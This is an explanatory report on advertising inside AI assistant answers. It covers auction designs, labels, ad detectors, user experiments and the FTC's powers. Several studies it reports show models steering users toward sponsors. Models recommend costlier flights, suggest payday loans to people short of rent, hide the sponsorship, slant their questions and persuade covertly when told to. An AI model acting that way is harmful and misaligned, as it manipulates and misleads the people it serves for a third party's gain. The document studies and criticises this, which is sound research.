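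Payment could also determine which tool the assistant uses. If one booking service pays to be the assistant's flight search, the traveller may never see a fare that only its competitors offer. Qiu and Mei point out that this is more severe than a low position on a search page, where the traveller can still find a competitor. The operator could at least disclose that the service paid to supply the results.

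### Ranking the options and choosing the questions

If the software gives the model a list of insurers, Larkfield could pay for a higher place on it. The traveller would see the recommendation but probably not the list. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) tested AI shopping agents and found that they looked at more listings than human shoppers do, and that a low position hurt a listing less. Listings in the middle were the least likely to be inspected. Position affected the final choice mainly when the model did less reasoning, so the value of a paid place depends on a reasoning setting the traveller may not know about.

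Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, found that shopping agents were less likely to choose products tagged "Sponsored" in a list and more likely to choose those with the platform's endorsement. An operator that tagged paid products honestly would therefore be charging advertisers for a label that put them at a disadvantage. It would earn more by selling a badge such as "our pick", the kind of wording that FTC staff criticised in 2002.

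Money can also influence the questions an assistant asks. Suppose Larkfield has the best medical cover, a rival has the best price, and both offer the same cover for lost luggage. The assistant asks whether medical or luggage cover matters more, but doesn't ask about price. A traveller who cares most about price may truthfully answer "medical cover", and the assistant then recommends Larkfield based on that answer.

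Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, used invented products and simulated shoppers to test whether the questions an assistant asks can steer its recommendation toward a sponsor. One model wrote the question, and a second model, which did not know who the sponsor was, made the recommendation. With neutral questions, the second model chose the sponsored product in 40% of the 40 cases. When the first model was told to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's, the figure rose to 70%. The shopper was worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. A milder instruction, which mentioned that the platform would benefit but told the model to remain helpful, changed no choices.

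The experiment is small and the harmful instruction was extreme, so it shows what is possible rather than what companies do. But an audit of only the final answer can miss the slant. A third model checked 20 of the recommendations that followed slanted questions and rated them all consistent with the visible evidence. It detected the slant only when it also checked whether the question covered the real trade-off. So a label would have to appear on the question, before the traveller replied.

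### Inserting text during writing

Software could also add an ad while the model is producing the answer, or write an ad-free answer first and then revise it to include one. If the ad is a separate sentence about Larkfield, the operator can easily label it.

A model's next words depend on the words already there. After a paid sentence about Larkfield's mountain rescue cover, the model may go on to compare the other insurers on mountain rescue, where Larkfield is strong. The label would mark the sentence Larkfield bought but not the comparison it led to. Adding the ad after the answer is complete avoids this, as long as the software doesn't change the rest of the text.

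### Fifteen mentions that nobody can find

Suppose an operator asks its assistant for a good travel insurer 100 times, and an insurer called Larkfield appears in 30 of the answers. Larkfield then pays for a line in the system prompt and appears in 45 of the next 100 answers to the same question. The payment caused about 15 mentions, but nobody can tell which of the 45 they were.

All 45 mentions came from the same model with the same instructions. About 30 of them would have occurred without the payment, but these look no different from the rest and may use the same words. If we assume the payment only adds mentions, each of the 45 has a one-in-three chance of being there because of it.

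The operator could label all 45 mentions. The label would be accurate if it meant "this company pays us", but wrong for 30 of them if readers took it to mean "this company is here because it paid". Some travellers would dismiss a recommendation that Larkfield had earned. If the operator labelled none, it would hide all 15 mentions that resulted from payment. If it labelled 15 at random, it would on average catch five of those, miss the other ten, and wrongly label ten that Larkfield had earned.

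A search company has an easier task because it can rerun its ranking formula without the payment and see that Larkfield would have been ninth. An assistant's operator could try something similar by regenerating each answer with the same random numbers but without the paid instruction. But the two texts diverge once a single word differs, and an equally valid way of using the random numbers could pick out a different 15 answers.

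Labels on Larkfield's name would also not show some of the payment's effects. If every answer names exactly three insurers, 15 extra mentions of Larkfield mean 15 fewer for its competitors. The payment may also have made the description of Larkfield more favorable in the 30 answers that would have mentioned it anyway.

A regulator could still measure a deal's overall influence by comparing answers produced with and without it. With 100 answers in each group, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 28 percentage points. With 1,000 in each group and the same rates, the range would narrow to between about 11 and 19. The regulator could therefore show that the deal had changed the answers without identifying any particular mention as paid. But it would need access to the assistant both with and without the deal, which normally only the operator has.

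### An auction over whole answers

If nobody can identify the paid mentions, an operator can't bill Larkfield for each one. Economists and computer scientists have proposed auctions that avoid this problem. *LERA* (2026) distinguishes auctions that choose ads before the model writes from those that work on answers the model has already drafted.

Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, propose an auction of the second kind. Each advertiser reports how much every candidate answer would be worth to it. The system then sets the chance of giving each answer so as to make this quantity as large as possible:

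Expected value to advertisers − τ × distance from the reference model

The reference model is the assistant without advertising. The distance, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The number τ (tau) sets how heavily the system counts that distance. A high τ keeps the answers close to what they would have been without ads, and a low τ gives advertisers more influence. The solution is:

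New probability ∝ reference probability × e^(total reported value ÷ τ)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and the system scales the results so that they add up to 100%. It can't evaluate every possible answer, so it drafts a limited number, weights them and picks one at random according to the weights. Soumalias and colleagues show that the resulting probabilities approach those given by the formula as the number of drafts grows.

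This auction could produce the deal in the example. Suppose τ is $1, and Larkfield is the only advertiser and values an answer that mentions it at 65 cents. The reference model mentions Larkfield 30% of the time. The formula multiplies 0.30 by e^0.65, or about 1.91, which gives 0.57, while the answers without Larkfield keep their weight of 0.70. Larkfield's new share is 0.57 ÷ (0.57 + 0.70), or 45%.

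The payment rule has to discourage advertisers from exaggerating, so it charges each one for the value its report takes away from other advertisers and for the distance it adds from the reference model. The rule can also add an amount that doesn't depend on the advertiser's own report. Larkfield has no competitors here, so it pays only for the distance, about 5 cents an answer. Over 100 answers it pays roughly $5, or 33 cents for each of the 15 extra mentions.

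If Larkfield claimed that a mention was worth $2, it would appear in 76% of answers but pay about 45 cents for each answer. Its average gain after payment would be 4 cents an answer, compared with 24 cents if it reported the true value.

Advertisers in the auction pay for a change in the odds, so the operator can bill them without identifying which mentions are paid. This also leaves the operator with no particular words to label. The auction protects the user only through the distance from the reference model, which measures how unusual an answer is, not how harmful it is. Leaving out Larkfield's exclusion for skiing accidents might be a small change by that measure and still matter a great deal to a skier.

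### An auction for each paragraph

*Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) proposes holding the auction before the model writes. It divides the answer into segments, which can be sentences, paragraphs or the whole text. For each segment, software retrieves relevant ads and multiplies each bid by the estimated chance of a click. Google ranked ads by the same number in 2002, but here the highest number doesn't always win, because an ad's chance of winning is proportional to its number.

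Suppose Larkfield bids $4 a click with a relevance of 0.02, and a rival bids $3 with a relevance of 0.04. Their rank numbers are 0.08 and 0.12. The rival would always win Google's auction, but it would win this one 60% of the time and Larkfield would win 40%.

These odds maximize logarithmic social welfare, which is the sum of each ad's value multiplied by the logarithm of its chance of appearing. Because a logarithm falls steeply as a chance approaches zero, maximizing this sum always leaves every bidder some chance. That suits a long answer, or a long series of answers, in which one rich advertiser could otherwise take every segment.

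The software multiplies each ad's rank number by a random luck factor. The highest result wins, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won with the same luck factors. If Larkfield draws 2 and the rival draws 1, Larkfield wins by 0.16 to 0.12 and pays 0.12 ÷ (0.02 × 2) = $3 a click. As in an ordinary second-price auction, an advertiser gains nothing by misreporting what a click is worth.

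The researchers found that separate auctions for single ads brought in more revenue, while one auction that placed several ads together produced text closer to the ad-free answer. They used that closeness to measure quality, but it is weak evidence of whether a reader would choose a better insurer.

This design is easier to label than an auction over whole answers because each paragraph can be traced to the ad that won it. The paragraph could carry the word "Sponsored" and the advertiser's name. The label would still not disclose any effect the ad had on later paragraphs. No public assistant is known to use either auction.

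### Twenty-three models and an expensive flight

Whatever kind of auction the operator uses, it depends on the model to carry out the deal. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models from seven families responded to a sponsorship instruction. The system prompt made the model a travel assistant on a booking website and asked it to favour three airlines. It used phrases such as "prioritize" or "try to guide", but did not require the model to recommend those airlines.

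The user wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model received two flight options with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the other cost $500 to $699. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the newer models, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

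The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to people with jobs such as neurosurgeon or senior attorney (64% of the time) than to people such as warehouse workers and single parents (49%). A surgeon who took the recommendation would still pay about twice as much for a similar flight, even if the lower rate for the second group may look considerate.

In a second experiment, the user had already chosen the cheaper airline and asked to book it, but every model sometimes brought up the sponsored flight. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about either flight. However, although nobody had told the models to hide the sponsorship, on average they failed to disclose it in 65% of the answers that mentioned the sponsored flight. The rate was 89% for GPT-5.1 and 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus, so a model that resisted the sponsor fairly well did not necessarily disclose the sponsorship.

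The travel website View from the Wing objected in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* that the study merely shows that models follow instructions, which is usually desirable. This is partly right, since the study is not evidence that any deployed assistant favours advertisers. But the same instruction produced very different results in different models, so obedience can't be the whole explanation. The article also pointed out that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, since a wealthy traveller might prefer to pay more for Emirates. That point has limited force here because the researchers chose the sponsors at random, so the expensive airline was no better on average.

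Wu and colleagues added an instruction telling the model to act only in the customer's best interests. Many models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, often more than 90% of the time. A company that relies on such an instruction to protect customers, or on one that requires disclosure, would need to test it on the model it uses.

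The role an operator gives the model may matter as well as the instruction. Li describes another study by Wadi and Ma, *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026), that varied whom a shopping agent acted for. According to its subtitle, role assignment induces sponsorship bias. This is consistent with the differences Wu and colleagues found.

### Repeating the test

*Just Ask for a Table* repeated these experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The researchers first had to correct three faults in their own programs, and the original paper's description would not have helped them avoid any of the three.

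Both studies used a separate model as a judge to classify the answers. The first attempt to repeat the original study had three faults. The judge's output limit was so low that it used all the space for reasoning and returned nothing, which made the rate of sponsored recommendations look like 4.7%. Some of the tested models put their answers in an unexpected part of the output, so the program stored a blank. The judge also had access to the tested model's private reasoning, found the word "sponsoring" there, and counted this as disclosure to the user, which made the rate of concealment look like 3%. After the corrections, the ten open-weight models failed to disclose the sponsorship in an average of 72% of the answers that mentioned the sponsored alternative.

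The main result held up. The open-weight models recommended the expensive flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%, and the two OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. These figures depend heavily on the judge. For the same 1,000 answers from the open-weight models, the rate was 47% with one judge, 65% with another and 71% with a third. The conclusion that many models comply with a sponsorship request is therefore more reliable than the exact percentage for any of them.

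The repeat also varied the booking site's commission. GPT-3.5 Turbo's sponsored recommendations depended far more on whether the customer could afford the flight than on how much the site would earn. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% made almost no difference, but raising the customer's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points.

A customer may be able to avoid most sponsored recommendations by adding a short request to their message. When the researchers added one asking the assistant to list the flights in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open-weight models and from 53% to zero in the two OpenAI models. Asking the assistant to drop its role and act as an independent adviser worked much less well, leaving the open-weight models at 20%.

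The paper's title overstates the table's effect. The request also told the model to choose by price, and a different request that told it to do so without a table cut the open-weight rate to 2.4%. Choosing by price works for two similar flights, but the cheapest travel insurance may exclude skiing. A traveller would have to know which features to compare, and a table can't include an insurer whose page the software never fetched.

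A table would be even less help to someone in financial trouble. In another experiment, users said they were short of rent or needed money for insulin, and the system prompt instructed the model to promote two payday lenders if it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. In Wu and colleagues' tests, every model except Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the loans more than 60% of the time. In the repeat, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o did so in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models in 958 of 1,000. The repeat counted answers by searching for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so it could have included some warnings against them. The researchers estimated that such errors were below 2%, but they had checked only 30 answers, too few to establish that. Even if the error were several times larger, most of the models would still have suggested a high-cost lender to someone who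 couldn't pay the rent.

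## Experiments on noticing and labelling sponsored answers

The flight experiments tested whether models would promote a sponsor, but no real customers took part. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using an assistant or a search page, and recorded how often participants chose a sponsored book and whether they noticed any steering.

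### Choosing an e-book

The researchers recruited Americans who regularly read e-books through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and picked one to receive afterwards. A fifth of the books they saw were "sponsored", though no publisher had paid. Software picked these books at random, so on average they were no better or worse than the others.

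There were two experiments, both preregistered, which means that the researchers filed their predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. The first, in January 2026, had three groups, none of which saw a label:

- Search placement: a search page with ten books at a time and the two sponsored ones at the top
- Chat placement: an assistant that showed five books in a row of cards, with the sponsored one first and neutral descriptions for all of them
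- Persuasion: the same assistant and cards, but with an instruction to steer the user towards the sponsored books

The second experiment, in February, kept the persuasion and had two groups:

- Labelled persuasion: a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and the word "Sponsored" beside those books
- Concealed persuasion: an instruction to persuade without letting the user notice

Each assistant ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Within each group, the results did not differ significantly between models.

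| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Books named correctly | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

### Position and persuasion

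Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the search page's 22.4% could be due to chance. With chat placement alone, the rate was a little above chance but not significantly higher than in search. Instructing the model to persuade then added 34 percentage points, although the cards and their order stayed the same. The increase therefore came mostly from the model's words and very little from the chat format.

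Salvi and colleagues emphasise that persuasion nearly tripled the search figure of 22.4%. The comparison between the two chats is more informative, because the search page offered sponsors only a position. Real search advertisers also write their own text, and a search page with persuasive descriptions might have exceeded 22.4%. Ads on Zomato's restaurant app had a larger effect than this search page did.

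The models promoted sponsored books with superlatives and emotional language, which were 96 points more common in descriptions of those books than in descriptions of the others. Links to the user's own tastes were 65 points more common, and the descriptions were 67 words longer on average. Plainly false claims were rare. The models also discouraged people from choosing the other books. They were 55 points more likely to attach caveats or warnings to an unsponsored book, and 42 points more likely to describe it in a flat, minimal way.

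Discouragement seems to have mattered more than praise. Conversations were most likely to end with a sponsored choice when the model hedged more about the unsponsored books. This is only an association, since the models chose their own tactics and may have hedged more with people who were already easy to persuade. If the hedging did influence choices, it is a serious problem for labels. An assistant might praise Larkfield, the invented insurer, and add that a cheaper rival "may not suit everyone". The word "Sponsored" after Larkfield's name would identify the praise as advertising, but the traveller would read the remark about the rival as impartial advice.

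### Who noticed

After participants chose a book, the researchers asked whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes identified the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored, or zero for anyone who reported no bias.

In the persuasion group, 22.3% of people reported bias, and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives a score of 17.9%. (For some of the other groups, the product differs slightly from the reported score because the researchers averaged their estimates across the five models.) The score was low mainly because most people noticed nothing; those who did notice were usually right about which books the assistant was promoting. On the search page, about one person in nine reported bias, but their picks were barely better than guesses, so some of them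 may simply have suspected a trick.

The label and warning raised the share who reported bias to 39.9%, so most people in this group reported no steering even though the researchers had told them to expect it. But the question was about bias, and a person could see the word "Sponsored", understand it and still feel that the assistant had treated them fairly. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people registered the label without using it to judge the assistant's advice. The 35.1% score therefore doesn't mean that 65% overlooked the label. To find out how many did, the researchers would have had to ask everyone which books were sponsored, which is closer to what Ofcom asked about search results.

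### What a fall of 5.7 points can show

People who saw the label and warning chose a sponsored book 55.5% of the time, 5.7 percentage points less than people who saw neither. Salvi and colleagues had predicted a fall, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their abstract accurately reports that labels "do not significantly reduce persuasion", but readers could easily take this to mean that labels don't work.

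The 95% confidence interval, adjusted for the ten comparisons among the five groups, runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. Persuasion had added about 34 points to chat placement. The best estimate is that the label and warning removed about a sixth of that increase, but they could have removed more than two-fifths of it, or none. The researchers chose groups of about 400 people to detect a difference of roughly 10 points. If the true fall was 5.7 points, they would have needed nearly 1,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, even without the adjustment for multiple comparisons.

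The comparison also lacks random assignment, because the unlabelled group took part in January and the labelled group in February. This probably made little difference, since the catalogue and recruitment website were the same and the gap was only about two weeks, but a single experiment with both groups would have been better.

The evidence that labelled persuasion still works is much stronger. People who saw it chose sponsored books 28.6 percentage points more often than people who saw neutral descriptions (adjusted interval: 19.5 to 37.8). An operator could not reasonably claim that a label makes a sales pitch as harmless as a neutral list.

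Some models even presented sponsorship as a sign of a book's quality or relevance, so the label favored the sponsor. A search engine that prints "Sponsored" above a link doesn't normally add a claim that sponsorship is a good sign. An operator could forbid its model to make such claims, but it would have to check that the model's answers left them out.

Concealment reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book more than labelling did. When the models had to hide their intent, they used less personal appeal and described the other books more fully, and the share fell to 40.7%. Only 14.6% of people reported bias, not significantly more than with placement alone. On these figures, an operator seeking to maximise sales would do better with an open, labelled pitch than with a hidden one. That gives it some reason to accept a labelling rule, but judging by the same figures, the rule would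 probably protect customers only modestly.

### A free book and a single conversation

The participants had little at stake. After choosing a book, they could keep it or take $1 instead. In every group more than 60% took the dollar, although the books cost $7.40 on average. People who care so little about a choice are probably easy to steer. A traveller buying insurance has more to lose, but may know less about insurance than a regular reader knows about books, so the effect on the traveller could be smaller or larger.

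The share who kept their book did not differ significantly between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had really convinced people. A simpler explanation is that the sponsored books were chosen at random, so people who followed the assistant's advice still got a book about as good as any other. But people who followed advice to book with an airline that charges twice as much for a similar flight would get a worse deal.

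The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. In the unlabelled persuasion group, that was roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book. This is some evidence that learning about payment affects people's choices, which is what the FTC means by materiality. But participants also learned that they had been in an experiment on manipulation, and some may have been reacting to that. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the label all along.

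No participant received a book. Because of practical difficulties, the researchers instead paid the retail price to each participant who had chosen to keep one. They discovered the problem only after collecting the data, so it can't have influenced anyone's choice.

Participants also had to promise not to look up the books elsewhere, whereas a traveller can open another tab. The study typically took 11 minutes, but over months users might trust an assistant more or learn to recognise its sales pitch. The researchers had explicitly told the models to persuade. A company might write a gentler instruction, and in Li's experiment on slanted questions a milder one changed no choices. So the 61.2% is best read as what an assistant can achieve when its operator tells it to sell, rather than as a forecast for every sponsored answer. A real advertiser could also do better, though, by paying to reach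 people whose tastes match its product.

### A label in the corner of the answer

In an earlier experiment, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that inferred users' interests from their conversations and worked a matching product into its answers. They reported the experiment in *GenAI Advertising*, the first version of *Ads that Talk Back*. They told 179 participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. The participants completed tasks such as writing a story, planning meals or drafting a cover letter, then used the chatbot as they liked. About a third saw no ads, a third saw unlabelled ads and a third saw labelled ads. Within each group, half used GPT-3.5 and half used GPT-4o.

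The label was a blue link reading "Sponsored" at the bottom right of any answer that contained an ad. Clicking it opened a box that listed the advertised products and explained why they had appeared. About half of the 58 people in the labelled groups did not notice the link, and at most four clicked it. More people asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop showing them than clicked the link. Tang and colleagues suggest building advertising controls into the conversation. This seems sensible, provided the model answers honestly when someone asks whether a company has paid.

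In the groups with ads, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but many did not think of them as advertising. One participant "felt like it was just giving suggestions". When a chatbot mentioned Marvel in a story it was helping to write, the user thought the mention was relevant and did not see it as promotion. People who read GPT-4o's answers with unlabelled ads rated the chatbot more credible and helpful than any other group did, including those who saw no ads.

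Those ratings are poor evidence that the ads didn't make the answers worse. When the researchers had a language model judge answers from a smaller version of GPT-4o, the ones with ads scored lower in every category. The label made participants trust the chatbot less and find it more intrusive.

Each of the six groups had only about 30 people, so the differences between them are rough estimates. The chatbot also advertised whenever a product was remotely relevant, an average of nearly eight times per conversation, which is probably more than a company would risk. With fewer ads, people might find the chatbot less intrusive but also have more trouble spotting the ads. The label was also weakly designed. It appeared below the answer and applied to all of it, so a user who saw it under a meal plan had to click to learn which ingredient was being advertised.

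### Trust and influence

In a survey of 48 people reported in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 64.6% considered advertising in AI answers unacceptable and only two people (4.2%) considered it acceptable. The survey is small, and opinions about advertising in general may not predict how people react to an ad they see. In *Monetizing the Conversation*, Zhuang, Chen and Wan (2026) placed ads above, below, beside or inside a chatbot's answers in two online experiments and found that the ads did not reduce satisfaction or trust.

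Low recognition of the ads may explain why this result seems to differ from Tang and colleagues' finding that a label lowered trust. People in Zhuang and colleagues' experiments had low explicit recognition of the ads inside answers, although the ads still left traces of the brand in their memory. Trust can survive advertising because people don't mind it or because they don't recognise it, and an operator can't tell which has happened from a stable trust score.

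A label may lower trust in an assistant without protecting the people who use it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested 2,610 people with a sycophantic assistant, meaning one that flatters users or agrees with them too readily. Some saw no label, some saw a notice that they were using AI, and the rest saw one of two warnings about sycophancy. Both warnings slightly lowered trust in the assistant and made it seem less objective, but they had limited effect on how much its advice influenced people. The study wasn't about advertising, but a "Sponsored" label could fail in the same way if people thought less of the assistant but still followed its recommendation.

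More encouraging evidence comes from a political experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group got no disclosure. A second saw a prominent card and banner labelling the content as AI-generated. A third saw the same label with the chatbot's actual instructions quoted on the card, including which side to argue for and the order not to reveal its goal.

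Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without disclosure and by 13.1 points with the AI label alone, but by only 6.3 points with the instructions on the card. Nearly everyone remembered the AI label, but they learned very little from it because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to a chatbot.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's evidence that the AI label failed is stronger than Salvi and colleagues' evidence about the "Sponsored" label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr decided in advance that any effect smaller than 3.7 points would be negligible, and showed that the label's effect fell within that limit. Salvi and colleagues' interval is 19 points wide, which is too wide to support a similar claim.

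Disclosing the instructions halved the political chatbot's influence, while the shopping label and warning removed perhaps a sixth. The real difference may be smaller, since the political disclosure could have removed as little as a third of the effect and the shopping disclosure more than two-fifths. The wording probably matters too. "Sponsored" describes the book, while the political card described what the chatbot was going to do and how. A commercial version might read "The operator has told this assistant to favour Larkfield and to play down other insurers", which would at least alert the traveller to the remark about the cheaper rival.

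Nobody has shown that this would work as well for purchases as it did for opinions on policy. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that people may get used to the notice, and that its accuracy depends on the honesty of the company that writes it. Their participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot, so the experiment could not measure how many people would have left after reading the card. People who saw the instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, which suggests that companies would not volunteer such a notice.

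*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested warnings that appear during a conversation when an assistant uses a manipulative tactic. The warnings significantly reduced how far participants' beliefs shifted and made participants more likely to doubt the assistant's good faith. After everyone had learned the assistant's true incentive, people who had seen the warnings still rated its advice lower than those who hadn't. Trust in AI in general fell whether or not people had seen the warnings, so an assistant that manipulates its users may damage the reputation of assistants that don't.

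Warnings of this kind could flag the unlabelled remarks about rivals. But an operator that earns money from the sponsor has little reason to warn users about its own tactics, so the warnings might have to come from third-party software.

### Software that looks for advertisements

Ordinary ad blockers rely on technical clues, such as the web address an ad loads from. A sponsored sentence is part of the answer's text, so a blocker can only detect it from the wording. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, tested seven detectors on 6,220 answers from AI search services. Language models had inserted advertisements into 1,904 of them.

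The researchers then considered how advertisers might try to avoid detection. They kept the same products and answers but had models rewrite the ads in four styles, each either overt or covert and either emotional or rational. An overt, emotional ad for Larkfield might use the phrase "pure peace of mind on the slopes", while a covert, rational one might mention that some policies, including Larkfield's, cover mountain rescue. The researchers also had newer models write some of the ads.

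The table shows the share of ads each detector found in the original test and in one of the hardest tests, where newer models wrote covert, rational ads.

| Detector | Original ads | Covert, rational ads from newer models |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, word by word | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| BERT, word by word | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT, sentence pairs | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| MiniLM, sentence pairs | 93.8% | 62.7% |
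| MPNet, sentence pairs | 92.6% | 59.2% |
| Random forest | 91.4% | 43.0% |
| Support-vector machine | 81.2% | 50.8% |

The first two detectors read the whole answer and decide whether each word, or part of a word, belongs to the product's name, the advertiser's name, other advertising text or none of these. The next three judge whether one sentence naturally follows another. The last two are much simpler programs that ignore context. They would run easily on a phone, but they fail when the style changes. The best detector found at least 98.8% of the ads in every test. It missed 22 of the 1,904 ads in its worst test, compared with three in the original test.

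Covert ads were harder to find than overt ones in all 28 comparisons, and the difference was significant in 26. Emotional ads were often easier to find than rational ones, perhaps because a model uses extra words to create a mood. An advertiser trying to avoid detection would therefore choose a dry, factual mention, which is also the kind readers are most likely to mistake for advice.

False alarms could be a problem if ads are rarer in ordinary use than in the test, where nearly a third of the answers contained one. The best detector wrongly flagged only about 0.2% of the answers without ads. If one answer in 100 contained an ad, then out of 10,000 answers it would find nearly all of the 100 ads and wrongly flag about 20 other answers. The random forest would find about 91 of the ads, if their style was familiar, and wrongly flag more than 500 other answers.

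Removing an ad is harder than finding one, because the software has to identify exactly where the ad begins and ends. The best detector marked 82% of the individual parts of an ad exactly right in the original test, and 69% for covert, rational ads from newer models. A blocker built on it would sometimes delete useful advice or leave part of the ad behind, so a warning beside the answer would be safer than automatic deletion.

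These results apply to ads that a model added to a finished answer. Heineking and colleagues did not test answers in which payment had influenced the wording throughout, as in an auction over whole answers. A detector recognises advertising language but has no information about who paid, so it could not distinguish Larkfield's paid mentions from identical unpaid ones. It would also find nothing if Larkfield had paid to keep a rival out of the answer.

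## The AI Advertising Disclosure Act and the FTC's existing powers

The FTC could act against hidden sponsorship in an assistant's answers without a new law. Its easiest case would be against an operator that promised independent answers and then sold influence over them, because the promise would be a false claim about the product. The Commission already brings such cases. It alleged that Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98.3% accurate, although the company's own tests on non-academic writing had put the figure at 53.2%. Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, described the case in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026). An operator that promised independent answers would be in much the same position as Workado if its contracts showed that Larkfield, the invented insurer, had paid to appear in more of them.

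If the operator had made no promises, the FTC would have to show that users reasonably expected unpaid advice and that failing to disclose the payment was likely to mislead them.

Section 5 also forbids unfair practices, and the test for unfairness doesn't depend on what anyone believed. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. An assistant that steered someone short of rent money towards a payday lender could cause such an injury, and the person could hardly avoid it without knowing that the lender had paid for the recommendation. The test is less useful in the traveller's case, because the traveller has lost little if Larkfield's policy is about as good as the others. The FTC would then have to rely on its deception authority.

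### A blog post from 2023

The FTC's plainest statement on sponsored answers is *The Luring Test*, a post on its business blog by FTC attorney Michael Atleson. Marketing Brew (2023) reported it in early May 2023, almost three years before ads came to ChatGPT. Atleson compared ads in generative AI with ads in search results and wrote that the output should "distinguish clearly between what is organic and what is paid". He added that people should know if an answer is steering them to a website, provider or product because of a commercial relationship.

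Atleson's staff blog post describes sponsorship within AI answers almost exactly, but it does not explain how a company could separate organic from paid content within one sentence. The post is also not legally binding.

The FTC has probably removed Atleson's post from its website. In March 2025 the agency removed four years of business guidance posts, according to a WIRED report quoted by Common Dreams, and Atleson's post dates from those years. Gizmodo put the number removed at more than 300. Removing the post would not change Section 5, so a company that hides sponsorship would gain no new defence. But companies could reasonably wonder whether the agency's current leaders agree with Atleson.

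### The FTC's position in 2026

The FTC does not seem to have issued guidance or brought a case in 2026 that deals directly with ads in AI assistants. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) noted that the agency's recent AI cases have concerned deceptive claims about AI tools. Mufarrige spoke to advertising lawyers in March, a month after ChatGPT's ads began, and discussed AI at some length without mentioning those ads.

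Speaking for himself, he expressed general views that suggest some caution about new disclosure duties. He said that car buyers need to know the full price, but that an explanation of internal combustion would probably confuse them. He supports narrow rules where Congress has given the FTC authority and there is strong evidence of harm.

Mufarrige also defended the Commission's decision in December 2025 to set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service. The FTC had accused Rytr in 2024 of giving others the means to deceive consumers with generated reviews. The Commission now considers it wrong to condemn a service because someone could misuse it. If a booking site secretly added "favour Larkfield" to the system prompt of a model it rented from another company, the FTC could still pursue the booking site, but would probably leave the model's maker alone unless the maker knew about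 the instruction.

The policy statement the FTC proposed in July comes closer to covering sponsored answers. It is mainly about ideology, but Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, describes it as covering undisclosed "ideological or other objectives". Earning money from a sponsor is an objective that users might not expect. Another law firm, Steptoe, points out that the proposal extends deception beyond claims about AI products to how companies design and optimise their models. That would help the FTC in a case about sponsored training data, where every sentence the company published might be true.

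The proposal would also set a fairly high standard for disclosure. A passage reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would require a company to make clear that it is prioritising objectives other than those consumers requested or would expect, so a line in the terms of service about "commercial partners" would not be enough.

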